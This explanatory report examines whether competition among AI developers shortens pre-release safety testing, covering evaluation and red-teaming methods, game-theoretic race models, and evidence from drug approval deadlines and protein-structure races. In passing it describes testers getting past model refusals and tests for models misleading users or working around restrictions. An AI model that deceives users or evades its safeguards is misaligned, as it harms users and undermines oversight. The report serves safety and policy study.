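# Competitive Pressure and Shortened Safety Testing Before AI Launches

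## What is tested before a release, and what a deadline can cut

Companies that build frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time, test each new model before releasing it. They look for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and for bad behaviour, such as misleading users or working around restrictions. The developer usually decides how long testing lasts and when to release the model. A handful of companies compete to offer the strongest model, so a rival's launch gives the others a reason to finish sooner. Critics, including former employees, argue that this pressure has cut testing short at several launches. Judging that claim requires knowing what the testing involves, because losing a week barely affects some kinds of test but makes others impossible.

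### From training to release

Training has two broad stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict text by processing a vast collection of writing and code. In post-training, the developer trains the model further to be an assistant that follows instructions and declines harmful requests. During training, engineers save versions of the model, called checkpoints or snapshots. A version that the company might ship is called a release candidate.

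Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one large developer's testing sequence. (A system card, which some companies call a model card, is the developer's published report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards.) Anthropic evaluates several snapshots during training, then determines the model's risk level from the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. Because some testing happens well before the model is finished, counting the days between the final version and the launch can understate the total testing time. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) found no meaningful change in the training summary for the models that followed.

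An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. The cheapest kind is automated, with software that gives the model questions or tasks and grades the answers. Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt by people or programs to make a model misbehave or reveal dangerous abilities. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an industry association's account of current practice, describes assessments of increasing difficulty. A relative assessment checks whether the new model is no more capable than one the developer has already judged safe to release. A bottleneck assessment tests for a particular skill that experts believe stands between an attacker and serious harm, such as laboratory technique. In a threat simulation, people work through a large part of an attack scenario with and without the model, and the difference in their success is the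 model's "uplift". Automated tests are quick but often give an incomplete picture, according to the Forum, while expert red-teaming and uplift studies take longer and give better evidence of real-world risk.

Any of these tests can miss an ability that the model has. Drawing out such abilities is called elicitation. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published by UK AISI, the British government institute that tests frontier models, lists the usual methods. These include better prompts, getting past the model's refusals, scaffolding (software around the model that lets it use tools or retry a task) and fine-tuning (further training on a narrow set of examples). Testers may also ask for a helpful-only model, which answers harmful requests as well as harmless ones, because a refusal can hide what a model can do.

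Evidence suggests that elicitation matters a great deal. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation behind it describes only a test setup. It also cites work by METR, a non-profit evaluator, in which differences in elicitation changed results on some multi-step tasks much more than differences between model versions did. UK AISI reported in 2026 that the measured capability of AI agents changes when tests allow them more computing power.

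Red-teaming can follow a model through much of its development. For the voice features of GPT-4o, OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes four phases between early March and late June 2024. Ten people tested early checkpoints, thirty tested checkpoints with the first safety measures, sixty-five tested later checkpoints and candidates, and sixty-five tested final candidates through the phone app. OpenAI used their findings to develop measurements and fixes. Testing also found rare cases in which the model imitated the user's voice, and OpenAI added a classifier, a program that checks each output, to end the conversation when the voice differs from the approved ones.

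External evaluators are testers outside the developer, such as METR, Apollo Research or a government institute. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds of external testing: independent evaluations, reviews of the company's own methods, and sessions in which specialists try the model on problems from their field. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes black-box access, where evaluators see only the model's inputs and outputs, from grey-box and white-box access, where they can also examine some or all of its internal workings. The testing window is the time between a tester's first access and the end of testing. An outside evaluator's window is separate from the developer's own, and Anthropic, for one, runs most of its evaluations in-house.

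Alongside the tests, the developer builds safeguards. It trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, adds classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, monitors use, and limits who gets access. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same trained model with different safeguards. Fable is for the public, and Mythos has looser limits for vetted users. Some companies also use a staged rollout, releasing a model to a small group first and to more users later. Internal deployment is the use of a model by the developer's own staff or systems before or without public release. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company introduced alignment evaluations that can block internal deployment, followed by a period of restricted use before more staff could run the model as a coding agent.

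The release decision comes last. Many developers publish a safety framework, a set of rules linking test results to safeguards and release decisions. Someone with authority weighs the results against these rules, and the developer normally publishes the system card with the model.

### A three-week plan in one week

Suppose a company has a release candidate ready on a Monday and has planned fifteen working days of final testing. A rival then announces a launch, and managers bring the release forward by ten working days.

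| Work | Three-week plan | One-week plan |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Days 1–3, with checks and re-runs on days 4–6 | Days 1–3, no re-runs |
| Elicitation | New prompts and scaffolding for this model, days 1–8 | Prompts and scaffolding from the previous model |
| Fine-tuned test version | Training on days 2–5, tests on days 6–8 | None |
| Expert red-teaming | Twelve experts, days 3–9 | Four experts, days 2–3 |
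| External evaluator's window | Days 1–9 | Days 1–3 |
| Repair | Further training and new filters, days 10–12 | Stricter filter settings, day 4 |
| Tests of the final checkpoint | Days 13–14 | None, although a last training update arrives on day 4 |
| Decision and publication | Day 15, with a full system card and the evaluator's report | Day 5, with a shorter card and the evaluator's report to follow |

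This is compressed testing, because a launch date has left it with less time, staff or scope than the company had planned or previously allowed. The durations are invented but close to real ones. In UK AISI's pilot scheme, automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. Tests with manual elicitation and some expert red-teaming take one to two weeks. Full expert red-teaming or an uplift study can take several weeks, so even the longer plan would leave barely enough time for an uplift study.

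The scheme also calls for a more intensive test when a quick one gives a worrying result. In the one-week plan, that result arrives on day three, too late for the more intensive test. The company still does a first check for every risk but loses most of the follow-up. Similarly, Charnock and colleagues write that outside evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new methods, build scaffolding for the particular model or re-run failed tests, and often find only obvious weaknesses. The likely errors are false negatives, in which dangerous abilities go unnoticed, though skipping re-runs also makes false alarms more likely. By this standard, the evaluator in the three-week plan is also short of time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations.

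Fine-tuned test versions are easy to drop because they require specialists and computing power as well as time. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and retrain, OpenAI fine-tuned it as an attacker might, to estimate the worst case. Outside assessors reviewed that work over several weeks, and OpenAI changed its method as a result.

The checkpoint that is tested may differ from the one that is released. Anthropic's biology and chemistry red-teamers generally used an earlier helpful-only snapshot of Mythos 5.1, which the company calls representative. (According to a summary in the same card, all the evaluations used the final snapshot, which seems inconsistent with this.) Such a mismatch need not result from haste, since human studies take time to arrange and a helpful-only model differs from the public one by design. A longer testing window can even widen the gap. Charnock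 and colleagues warn that a model may change a good deal during 20 business days. A second round of tests on the final version closes the gap, but a fixed release date reduces the time for that round because it comes last.

Repairs suffer for the same reason. An early version of GPT-4o correctly refused to identify a speaker by voice in 83 per cent of test cases, and the deployed version did so in 98 per cent. On questions that invited the model to guess a speaker's traits, accuracy rose from 60 to 84 per cent. OpenAI attributes these improvements to further post-training, which takes time to do and to check. After such repairs, developers run regression tests, which repeat attacks from earlier testing periods. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists these tests among the checks on GPT-6 Astra.

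A developer short of time can tighten its filters instead. The filters then block more harmless requests, but the product need not be more dangerous. Anthropic accepted this tradeoff with Fable 5.1, whose cybersecurity classifiers block some benign uses while the company works on their accuracy. It gave the model's greater ability as the reason, not a launch date.

A company can publish test results late without delaying the release. Nineteen days after launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI corrected health scores in the system card that had come from a misconfigured evaluation. External evaluators may have to wait longer to publish, because OpenAI's contracts require them to get its written approval first.

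More staff and computing power can make up for some of the lost time, because many tests can run at the same time. They help less with finding a fault, repairing it and testing the repair, because those steps have to happen in order.

### Short testing, its cause and its consequences

Accounts of rushed launches often merge three claims: that testing was short, that competition shortened it, and that the short testing led to harm. These claims need different evidence because any one of them can be true while the next is false.

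Showing that testing was short requires the dates on which a named tester started and finished, a list of the work done in that time, and a comparison with either the original plan or the same company's earlier practice. The fact that an external evaluator had four days is little evidence of how long the developer's own staff had. A test programme can also be small for reasons other than a lack of time. For example, Anthropic may leave out uplift trials for models that do not push the frontier, because it considers the results unlikely to change its risk assessment.

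Competition brought a launch forward only if the company would have launched later had its rival done nothing. The best evidence comes from the people who made the decision, or from messages and minutes of the time. A launch one day after a rival's is some evidence, but a company conference, a promise to customers or the cost of idle computing capacity could have fixed the same date, and testing may have shrunk because the company had automated it.

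Harm is the hardest to trace to short testing, because the claim compares what happened with something that did not happen: the same launch after longer testing. Longer testing would have had to find the fault, the developer would have had to act on the finding, and the remedy would have had to work. As a rough formula,

harm avoided = P(find) × P(act, if found) × P(remedy works, if tried) × harm that occurred.

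With invented values of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, the extra testing would have prevented about a quarter of the harm on average. Any of these factors can be close to zero. For example, if the developer already knew of the fault and shipped anyway, more days of testing would probably have changed little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also concludes that some harms appear only in deployment and that pre-deployment testing cannot anticipate every way a model may fail. A bad outcome after a short test is therefore weak evidence that too little testing caused it. A launch without incident is also weak evidence that the testing was enough, since the model may have had a serious fault that nobody happened to exploit.

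Researchers can still estimate parts of this chain. They can test the released checkpoint for longer. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) also proposes taking the openings of past conversations, stripped of identifying details, having a candidate model write the next reply, and auditing the results. The method is meant for forecasting, but researchers could also apply it to a saved checkpoint after an incident. If the old conversations resemble the use that went wrong, the results could indicate whether the fault was detectable before release. Outsiders would mostly have to rely on public chat collections, which are no substitute for a company's own records.

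Each kind of evidence supports only some of these claims. Theoretical models of races show when a rival gives a company reason to cut testing, but not how often companies do it. Studies of drug approval, science and software measure how deadlines and rivals affected quality in those fields, but apply to AI only by analogy. Insiders can describe motives, but they usually see only one part of a company and sometimes have a grievance. Companies' explanations of failed launches are more credible when they admit fault than when they excuse it. Release dates and testing windows can show that testing was short, but seldom why, and decision rules show who could have held back a launch. System cards contribute to most of this evidence, but have gaps on elicitation. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that none of the reports it examined gave full details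 of elicitation or concrete conditions that would prove the report's conclusions wrong. Comparisons of short and long tests on the same model come closest to showing what would have happened with more time, but they cover only the first step, whether longer testing would have found the fault.

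## What models of a race predict about testing time

Formal models separate two competitive pressures that shorten a company's testing, and they show which conditions would weaken them. If every day of delay sends customers elsewhere, the company will stop testing early regardless of when its rival launches. The rival's launch date starts to matter when launching first brings an advantage.

### Two labs and an unfound flaw

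Suppose two AI labs each have a finished model that may contain a serious flaw. After d days of testing, a lab's expected loss from a flaw it has not found is 30 × e^(−d/10), in arbitrary units. Ten days of testing reduce this loss from 30 to about 11, and twenty days reduce it to about 4. The lab also loses 1 unit for each day of delay, of which 0.8 goes to the rival as customers switch and 0.2 goes to neither lab.

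One more day of testing lowers the expected loss by about 3 × e^(−d/10). A lab acting alone tests until this benefit falls to 1, the amount it loses by launching a day later, which takes 10 ln 3, or about 11 days. If the labs decided together, 0.8 of that amount would cancel out, because one lab loses it and the other gains it. Only the remaining 0.2 would count, so they would test for 10 ln 15, or about 27 days. Neither figure includes harm to outsiders. If that harm triples the expected loss, the best testing time for labs and outsiders combined is 10 ln 45, or about 38 days.

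The table gives one lab's total cost, after subtracting what it gains from its rival's delay.

| | Rival tests for 11 days | Rival tests for 27 days |
|---|---|---|
| Lab tests for 11 days | 12.2 | −0.7 (a small gain) |
| Lab tests for 27 days | 20.3 | 7.4 |

Both labs would be better off if both tested for 27 days, but a lab saves 8.1 units by stopping after 11 days, whatever its rival does. Its choice therefore doesn't depend on its rival's, and news of an earlier launch by the rival would not change it. Competition still shortens testing, because with no rival to switch to, most customers might have waited, and the lab would have tested for up to 27 days.

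Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then at OpenAI, call this kind of situation a collective action problem in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They list five things that make a company more likely to cooperate: confidence that others will cooperate, a large gain if everyone does, a small loss if the others do not, little to gain from exploiting the others' caution, and a heavy loss if nobody cooperates. In the table, confidence alone does not lead to cooperation, because a lab that is certain its rival will be cautious still saves 8.1 units by cutting its own testing. The payoffs would have to change, or the labs would have to face the same choice repeatedly. Askell and colleagues point out that companies in a repeated game can build trust early and punish those who break it.

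### A prize for being first

The model can also include a prize of 20 units for the lab that becomes market leader. Luck affects who wins, but each day's lead multiplies a lab's odds of winning by about 1.22. If p is the lab's chance of winning, a day of delay then lowers its expected payoff by 1 + 4p(1 − p) units. The added loss, 4p(1 − p), is greatest when the labs have equal chances and almost disappears when one is far ahead.

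How long a lab tests now depends on when it expects its rival to launch. If it expects a launch on day 30, it tests for about ten days. If the rival moves its launch to day 8, the lab cuts its testing to about five days, and two labs that keep responding to each other both end up testing for about four. If the rival launched three weeks before the lab began testing, the prize is already gone and the lab tests for 11 days again. If both labs launch on the same day, the best day is still day 27, because one of them gets the prize whichever day they share.

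*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models an extreme version in which only the winner builds anything. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI. The project succeeds with probability s, and the winner then gets 1. Otherwise there is a disaster and everyone gets 0. A losing team gets 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is the "enmity" between teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

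In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All n teams then choose the same safety level s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth s × e. But the cut also raises the risk of disaster by ε in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. These effects balance at s = μ/(en), so the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

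The model's formulas give these probabilities of disaster for some sample values:

| Teams | Enmity e | Range of capability μ | No capabilities known | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Risk always rises with hostility between teams and usually rises with the number of teams. It falls as μ rises, because a team then gains less from skimping on safety. But when teams know only their own capability and μ is high, adding teams can make the race safer, because only weak teams skimp on safety and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others.

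Later models mostly agree that firms race harder when there are more of them. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find a critical number of firms above which they race towards artificial general intelligence even though each expects to lose by reaching it. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates harm that falls on others from the contest for a prize, as the worked example does. In this model a lab accepts another month of delay only if the month removes enough of the accumulated risk of catastrophe. With three labs, the required reduction is 33 times what it would be if they decided together, and it rises further with a fourth. The contest accounts for about nine-tenths of the requirement, but Gan did not measure that share. It follows from setting the strength of the contest to reproduce an assumed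 speed of racing. The model also concerns the pace of research over months or years, not the last weeks before a launch. If each extra lab brings its own fixed risk, labs need not race harder as their number grows, although the total risk still rises in the cases that Gan calculated.

### What rivals know about one another

When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the leader in the 2013 model chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity between teams. If enmity is 1, a leader with a lead of 0.3 accepts a 70 per cent chance of disaster, while one with a lead of 1 takes no risk. A larger lead therefore improves safety, but knowledge of capabilities can reduce it by showing the leader that a rival is close behind. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams are safest when they don't know any team's capabilities, including their own.

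That finding depends partly on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to a race between two states. Their "decisiveness" parameter sets how much a small lead raises the chance of winning. When it is low, a state gains little by cutting safety, so both are careful, and raising it usually makes the race more dangerous. The race is still safest when neither state knows any capabilities, but unless decisiveness is high, it is now safer for both states' capabilities to be public than for each state to know only its own. Public knowledge makes closely matched states cut safety sharply, but it makes states that are far apart take more care, and the second effect is larger when luck plays a big part.

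The paper illustrates this with two Cold War cases. In 1957 the United States wrongly believed it was far behind in long-range missiles and built them in a hurry, whereas the Soviet launch of Sputnik showed how close the space race was and set off a different kind of rush. These cases fit the model but don't test it, because they were chosen as illustrations. AI companies can measure a rival's released models, but they often have to guess what it will release next.

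Emery-Xu and colleagues also cite a dynamic model by Stafford and others in which a wider gap between rivals lowers risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another study of rival states, a moderately hostile laggard does not use a risky technology until it has caught up. In commercial AI, the runner-up's safety also matters because it releases its model too. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's safety affect the outcome, both sides chose less safety because each had to share the benefit of its own caution.

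Knowing whether a rival has stopped is different from knowing what it can do, and it can affect whether a firm stops too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that keep improving a technology while the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits grows. At low risk, each firm continues whatever the other does. At high risk, each wants to stop only if the other stops. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If they find out slowly, racing until disaster can become an equilibrium. It is the only equilibrium if they also have too little trust in each other's rationality, so trust matters here, unlike in the 11-day example.

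Fudenberg and Koh open with a public exchange from January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh take this as a sign that firms would slow down if their rivals did. The exchange is weak evidence for that, because a lab in the 11-day example would also welcome a binding agreement to test for 27 days, but would break it if it could.

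### Short races, long races and waiting

The length of a race also changes the incentives. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) model a population of developers who copy whichever strategy earns the most. Safe developers move at speed 1 and unsafe ones at a faster speed s, but an unsafe developer has a probability r of a setback that wipes out its gains. When the final prize is far larger than anything earned on the way, unsafe developers reach it s times as fast but keep it with probability 1 − r. Developers therefore do better if everyone is safe than if everyone is unsafe when r > 1 − 1/s.

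Safe behaviour spreads only under a stricter condition. A safe developer gets half the prize on average against another safe one and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets the whole prize against a safe one and half against another unsafe one, which is three times the safe developer's total before allowing for speed and risk. Safety therefore wins out only when r > 1 − 1/(3s). If unsafe work is one and a half times as fast, the thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. The range between them is called the "dilemma zone", where developers would all do better by being safe but drift into being unsafe.

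Han and colleagues argue that regulation would do more harm than good below the lower threshold. But they measure welfare as the racers' average payoff, so counting harm to the public could reverse that conclusion. In a long race, where regular earnings outweigh the final prize, safe strategies come to dominate at levels of risk that would produce unsafe behaviour in a short race. The current market may be closer to a long race, because companies earn revenue from each model and then launch another. Askell and colleagues also say AI development may be a perpetual race to stay ahead, though they expect companies would still hurry when the gap between them is small.

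People playing such a game seem to respond to their rivals. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe steps and faster, riskier ones. Raising the maximum risk of a setback from 60 to 90 per cent did not significantly change how often people chose the risky option, and their general taste for risk did not predict it either. Both results contradicted the researchers' preregistered hypotheses. In a later exploratory analysis of 338 participants, people took more risks after their opponent had done so and when they were behind. This pattern resembles the worked example with a prize, but the players were not executives, and the researchers looked for it only after their predictions had failed.

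Competition can also make companies wait. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models the launch decision most closely. In it, two firms can each deploy now or run a beta test and decide later. Deploying first wins a larger market share but also reveals to both firms whether the technology is safe. If beta tests are perfectly accurate, the firms would earn the most if both tested first, but the advantage of moving first can push both to deploy immediately. Sometimes a firm hurries only because it expects the other to, which the paper calls a race driven by fear of missing out.

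Firms are more likely to race when their technologies are similar. If one firm's technology is safe, its rival's probably is too, so a firm that waited would lose the market to a successful product. But if beta tests reveal little, similarity may also lead each firm to hold back and let the other discover the problems. As the chance that the technology is unsafe rises, firms in the model go from deploying too early, to deploying too little, to not deploying early at all. Askell and colleagues also doubt that moving first is always an advantage, since late entrants can learn from the leader's research and customers. Without a first-mover advantage, most of the competitive pressure in these models disappears.

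### Reputation, liability and the "race to the top"

The worked example assumes that nobody rewards careful testing and that a lab pays nothing for harm to outsiders. Changing those assumptions lengthens testing a good deal. If the law made the lab pay for all the harm, it would test for 10 ln 9, or about 22 days. If instead each day of testing brought it half a unit of extra business, it would test for 10 ln 6, or about 18 days. With both changes, it would test for about 29 days. That is still less than the 38 days that would be best for everyone, because the lab counts customers lost to its rival as a cost.

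Real incentives are probably weaker than these. Askell and colleagues point out that customers can hardly judge the safety of a complex model, that many of the people harmed would not be customers, and that a company cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns. They think drug companies avoid a race to the bottom because regulation, liability and the market together make them bear more of the cost of failure. Reputation deters shortcuts only if someone discovers them in time. In the race model by Han and colleagues, also used in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), customers reject the product of a developer caught ignoring safety, but the developer loses only that round's earnings, which matter little in a short race for a huge prize.

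Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that companies can strengthen these rewards themselves through a "Race to the Top", in which one company shows that a responsible practice is feasible and market forces then push others to copy it. The main example is recruitment. When candidates join Anthropic because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates have done so. In the worked example, the practice attracts staff or customers, so the company loses less by testing for another day. The evidence is one executive's account of events that favour the company's strategy, and interest from a rival does not show that the rival tests for longer. Amodei also calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real"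 and wants legislation that includes testing and auditing.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, had already responded to the general idea of a race to the top in *Don't rely on a race to the top* (2025). Adler accepts that competition fixes some faults, since customers complain about unreliable models and companies quickly fix them. But safety requires every relevant developer to follow good enough practices, and one developer's good example doesn't oblige others to follow it. Anthropic often cites its safety framework as a success of the race to the top, but Meta took 17 months longer to publish one. Adler therefore wants minimum safety practices for all frontier developers, in addition to competition. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, goes further, objecting that Anthropic's strategy also speeds up the race for capability and that its "top"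 is far too low.

The worked example supports Adler on this point. A lab that moves to 27 days on its own loses 8.1 units, while a rule that holds both labs to 27 days leaves each 4.8 units better off. The race to the top can achieve the same result only if the rewards for caution are large and every lab wants them. However, a minimum standard is weaker if it covers only one activity. In Gan's model, when every lab's safety research rose from 5 to 25 per cent of its computing power, the labs raced faster, and the probability of catastrophe fell from 75 to 54 per cent. It was 4 per cent when the labs also chose their pace jointly. Similarly, a company with a fixed testing period could try to recover the lost days by rushing the training that comes before it.

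## Drug approval, laboratory science and software: measured effects of deadlines and rivals

Models of a race show why a deadline or a rival could shorten testing, but not how much harm follows. AI companies provide little evidence of that harm because they launch few frontier models and keep most of their testing records private. Drug regulators, structural biologists and open-source programmers leave public records of when they finished their work and what errors were found later. Researchers have used those records to estimate the effects of haste.

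### Drugs approved just before a deadline

In 1992 the US Congress allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves new drugs, to charge companies for its reviews. In return, the agency accepted deadlines of six months for priority drugs and 12 months for others. Congress cut the 12-month deadline to ten months in 1997. A 2008 study by Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that, after the 1992 law passed, the FDA was 3.4 times as likely to approve a drug in the last two months before its deadline as at other times in the review. According to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), those drugs were three times as likely to be withdrawn later, and two to seven times as likely to receive a "black box" warning, the most severe kind on a drug's label. The drugs did not look riskier at the outset. They were no more likely, for example, to be the first of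 their class or to have gone to outside advisers.

The FDA replied that it could not reproduce the numbers. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* also reported that a deputy director, Douglas Throckmorton, objected that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. Carpenter admitted to missing four or five black-box warnings but said that many more were missing from the FDA's own records. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety Risks* gives the corrected result: 15 per cent of 88 near-deadline drugs had a severe safety problem, compared with 5 per cent of 226 others. The original figures were 14 and 3 per cent, so the ratio between the two rates fell from almost five to three. The corrected percentages represent only about 13 and 11 drugs. If five of those 13 cases were mistaken,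 the near-deadline rate would fall to 9 per cent.

*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) returned to the question with a longer record and gives strong evidence that deadlines changed the timing of approvals. For priority drugs, the chance of approval in month six was eight times that in month four, and it fell almost twelvefold by month eight. For other drugs, approvals bunched in month 12 under the first limit and began to bunch in month ten under the second, though the drop afterwards was less clear. Drugs approved near the deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a new black-box warning and almost seven times the odds of a safety withdrawal. The study suggests that deadlines squeezed the last stage of review, when the agency settles the label and the plan for managing risks. It also explains that an agency might accept this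 because everyone can see a missed deadline at once, while the harm from a poor decision appears years later, if at all.

The link between deadlines and drug safety is still disputed. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argued that the 2012 analysis contained clear errors and omitted obvious alternative explanations. After cleaning the data and adding variables, they found no robust or statistically significant relationship. A later study by FDA officials, summarised by Mezher (2017) in *FDA Officials*, covered more than 200 drugs and found that closeness to the deadline did not help predict later warnings or withdrawals. But only 11 of the drugs were withdrawn and 30 received new warnings, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

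Work by other researchers is especially useful because FDA staff have a reason to defend their agency and Carpenter's group has a reason to defend its first finding. Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, followed 222 products that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. They also counted the FDA's public notices about new risks, which gave them 123 events to analyse. Safety problems were 1.9 times as frequent after near-deadline approvals as after others (95 per cent confidence interval 1.19 to 3.05). This result makes a moderate effect more likely than none. The sevenfold figure for withdrawals is less certain because withdrawals are so rare.

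Downing and colleagues also found that products reviewed in under 200 days had less than half as many safety problems as the rest, perhaps because easier applications went through faster. A short review was not a bad sign in itself, and a short testing period for an AI model need not be one either. A decision made just before a deadline would be a better warning sign.

Informal deadlines can also have this effect. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, looked at approvals in the United States, Europe and Asia. They knew of no regulator that formally judged its staff on year-end output, yet 18.6 per cent of approvals came in December, more than double the average for other months. Drugs approved in December had about 20 per cent more reported adverse effects, and the excess was larger in years when December's share of approvals was higher.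 Differences in disease, market size and novelty did not explain the pattern, and companies did not seem to be timing their applications to exploit it. Cohen and colleagues estimate that rushed reviews caused between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year, but they could not count the patients who benefited from laxer approval.

An AI company that announces a launch date sets itself a similar informal deadline. Missing it brings criticism, which Carpenter told Harvard Magazine was also the FDA's main penalty for missing any single deadline. In a model that Carpenter built with Justin Grimmer, doubling the penalty for lateness can quadruple the error. However, FDA reviewers do not sell the drugs they approve or lose customers to a rival agency. Their deadline also limits only the time for reviewing the evidence, because the clinical trials, which typically last five to ten years, are already over.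 An AI launch date can shorten the tests themselves. Both differences suggest that the effect could be larger in AI, although a company can postpone its own launch more easily than the FDA can change its deadlines.

The drug study's method could not show whether rushed AI launches lead to more serious failures. If ten of 30 launches were rushed and serious failures followed at the study's corrected rates, there would be one or two failures among the rushed launches and one among the other 20. That difference could easily be due to chance.

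### Protein structures and the fear of being scooped

*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) measures the effect of rivalry without a fixed deadline, whereas the drug studies measure deadlines alone. Its subjects are structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and gain more credit if they publish first. Like AI companies, these teams work largely in secret and have to guess how far along their rivals are.

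The field is unusual because outsiders can score the quality of each result. Scientists deposit their structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, where software calculates or checks several measures of quality. These include the fineness of detail in the X-ray data, how well the proposed structure fits about a tenth of the data that the scientists set aside while building it, and the number of chemical bonds at implausible angles. Hill and Stein combined these three measures into an index for about 20,000 structures, each the first of its kind in the archive.

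Hill and Stein counted a project as a race if a second team had already deposited the same or a very similar protein when the first team's structure became public. But this measure includes only races that lasted almost to the end, while how much scientists hurry depends on the races they fear. They therefore relied mainly on a project's "potential". They predicted how often other scientists would cite each structure, using only facts known before the work began, such as the organism, the gene and the number of earlier papers about the protein. More promising projects should attract more rivals.

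Hill and Stein compared projects at the 90th percentile of potential with projects at the 10th. The more promising projects were about 60 per cent more likely to be in a race, took over two months less to finish, and were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. Among projects under the same lead scientist, the quality gap narrows to about 0.5 standard deviations, and the difference in time is no longer statistically significant. The measure of time also leaves out the slow work of growing crystals, because it starts when a team collects its X-ray data. The evidence for lower quality is therefore stronger than the evidence for faster work.

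The low quality of promising structures does not seem to be due only to those proteins being harder to solve. Adjusting for the proteins' size and complexity made little difference. Hill and Stein's more convincing check used structures from publicly funded groups whose task is to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups publish only about a fifth of their structures in journals, against more than four-fifths for other scientists, so they have less reason to fear losing a race. If difficulty explained the low quality of promising structures, these groups' work should show the same pattern, but the pattern was weaker.

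Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment with researchers from several fields, randomly varying how much competition a project appeared to face. Those told to expect more competition said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks. Of their findings, this is the closest to AI testing because it separates checking from the rest of the work. Unlike the archive, however, the experiment records what researchers said they would do rather than what they did.

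Researchers may hurry partly because they overestimate the harm of being beaten to a result. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2023), Hill and Stein found that teams who came second were only 2.6 per cent less likely to publish. The loss of prestige was greater, as their projects were nearly 20 per cent less likely to appear in a top journal, according to iSchools, an association of university information schools. iSchools also describes a survey in which 877 structural biologists overestimated both how likely they were to lose a race and how much losing would harm them. An AI company that made the same mistake about a rival's launch could cut testing for very little gain.

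The quality of the structures mostly recovered in the long run because other teams later solved the same proteins again. But improving a structure usually requires a new experiment, which costs around $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate the total cost since 1971 at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion, and argue that it would have been cheaper for the first team to slow down.

Of the three fields, laboratory science has the incentives most like those of AI companies, since rivals rather than regulators set the pace. It also suggests that pressure will be greatest on the most valuable AI models, which may be the ones that most need testing. The size of the effect can't be applied to AI, however, because a blurred protein structure is less useful but not dangerous. Hill and Stein also measured the quality of the whole piece of work, whereas an AI company could cut its safety tests and still release a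 more capable model than its last.

### Firefox's six-week releases

Software companies often move to more frequent releases, partly to keep up with competitors. In 2011, the web browser Firefox began releasing a new major version every six weeks, as Google's Chrome already did. Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, argued that small, frequent releases improve quality. One possible reason is that a programmer whose feature isn't ready waits only six weeks for the next release, and so has less to gain by rushing it.

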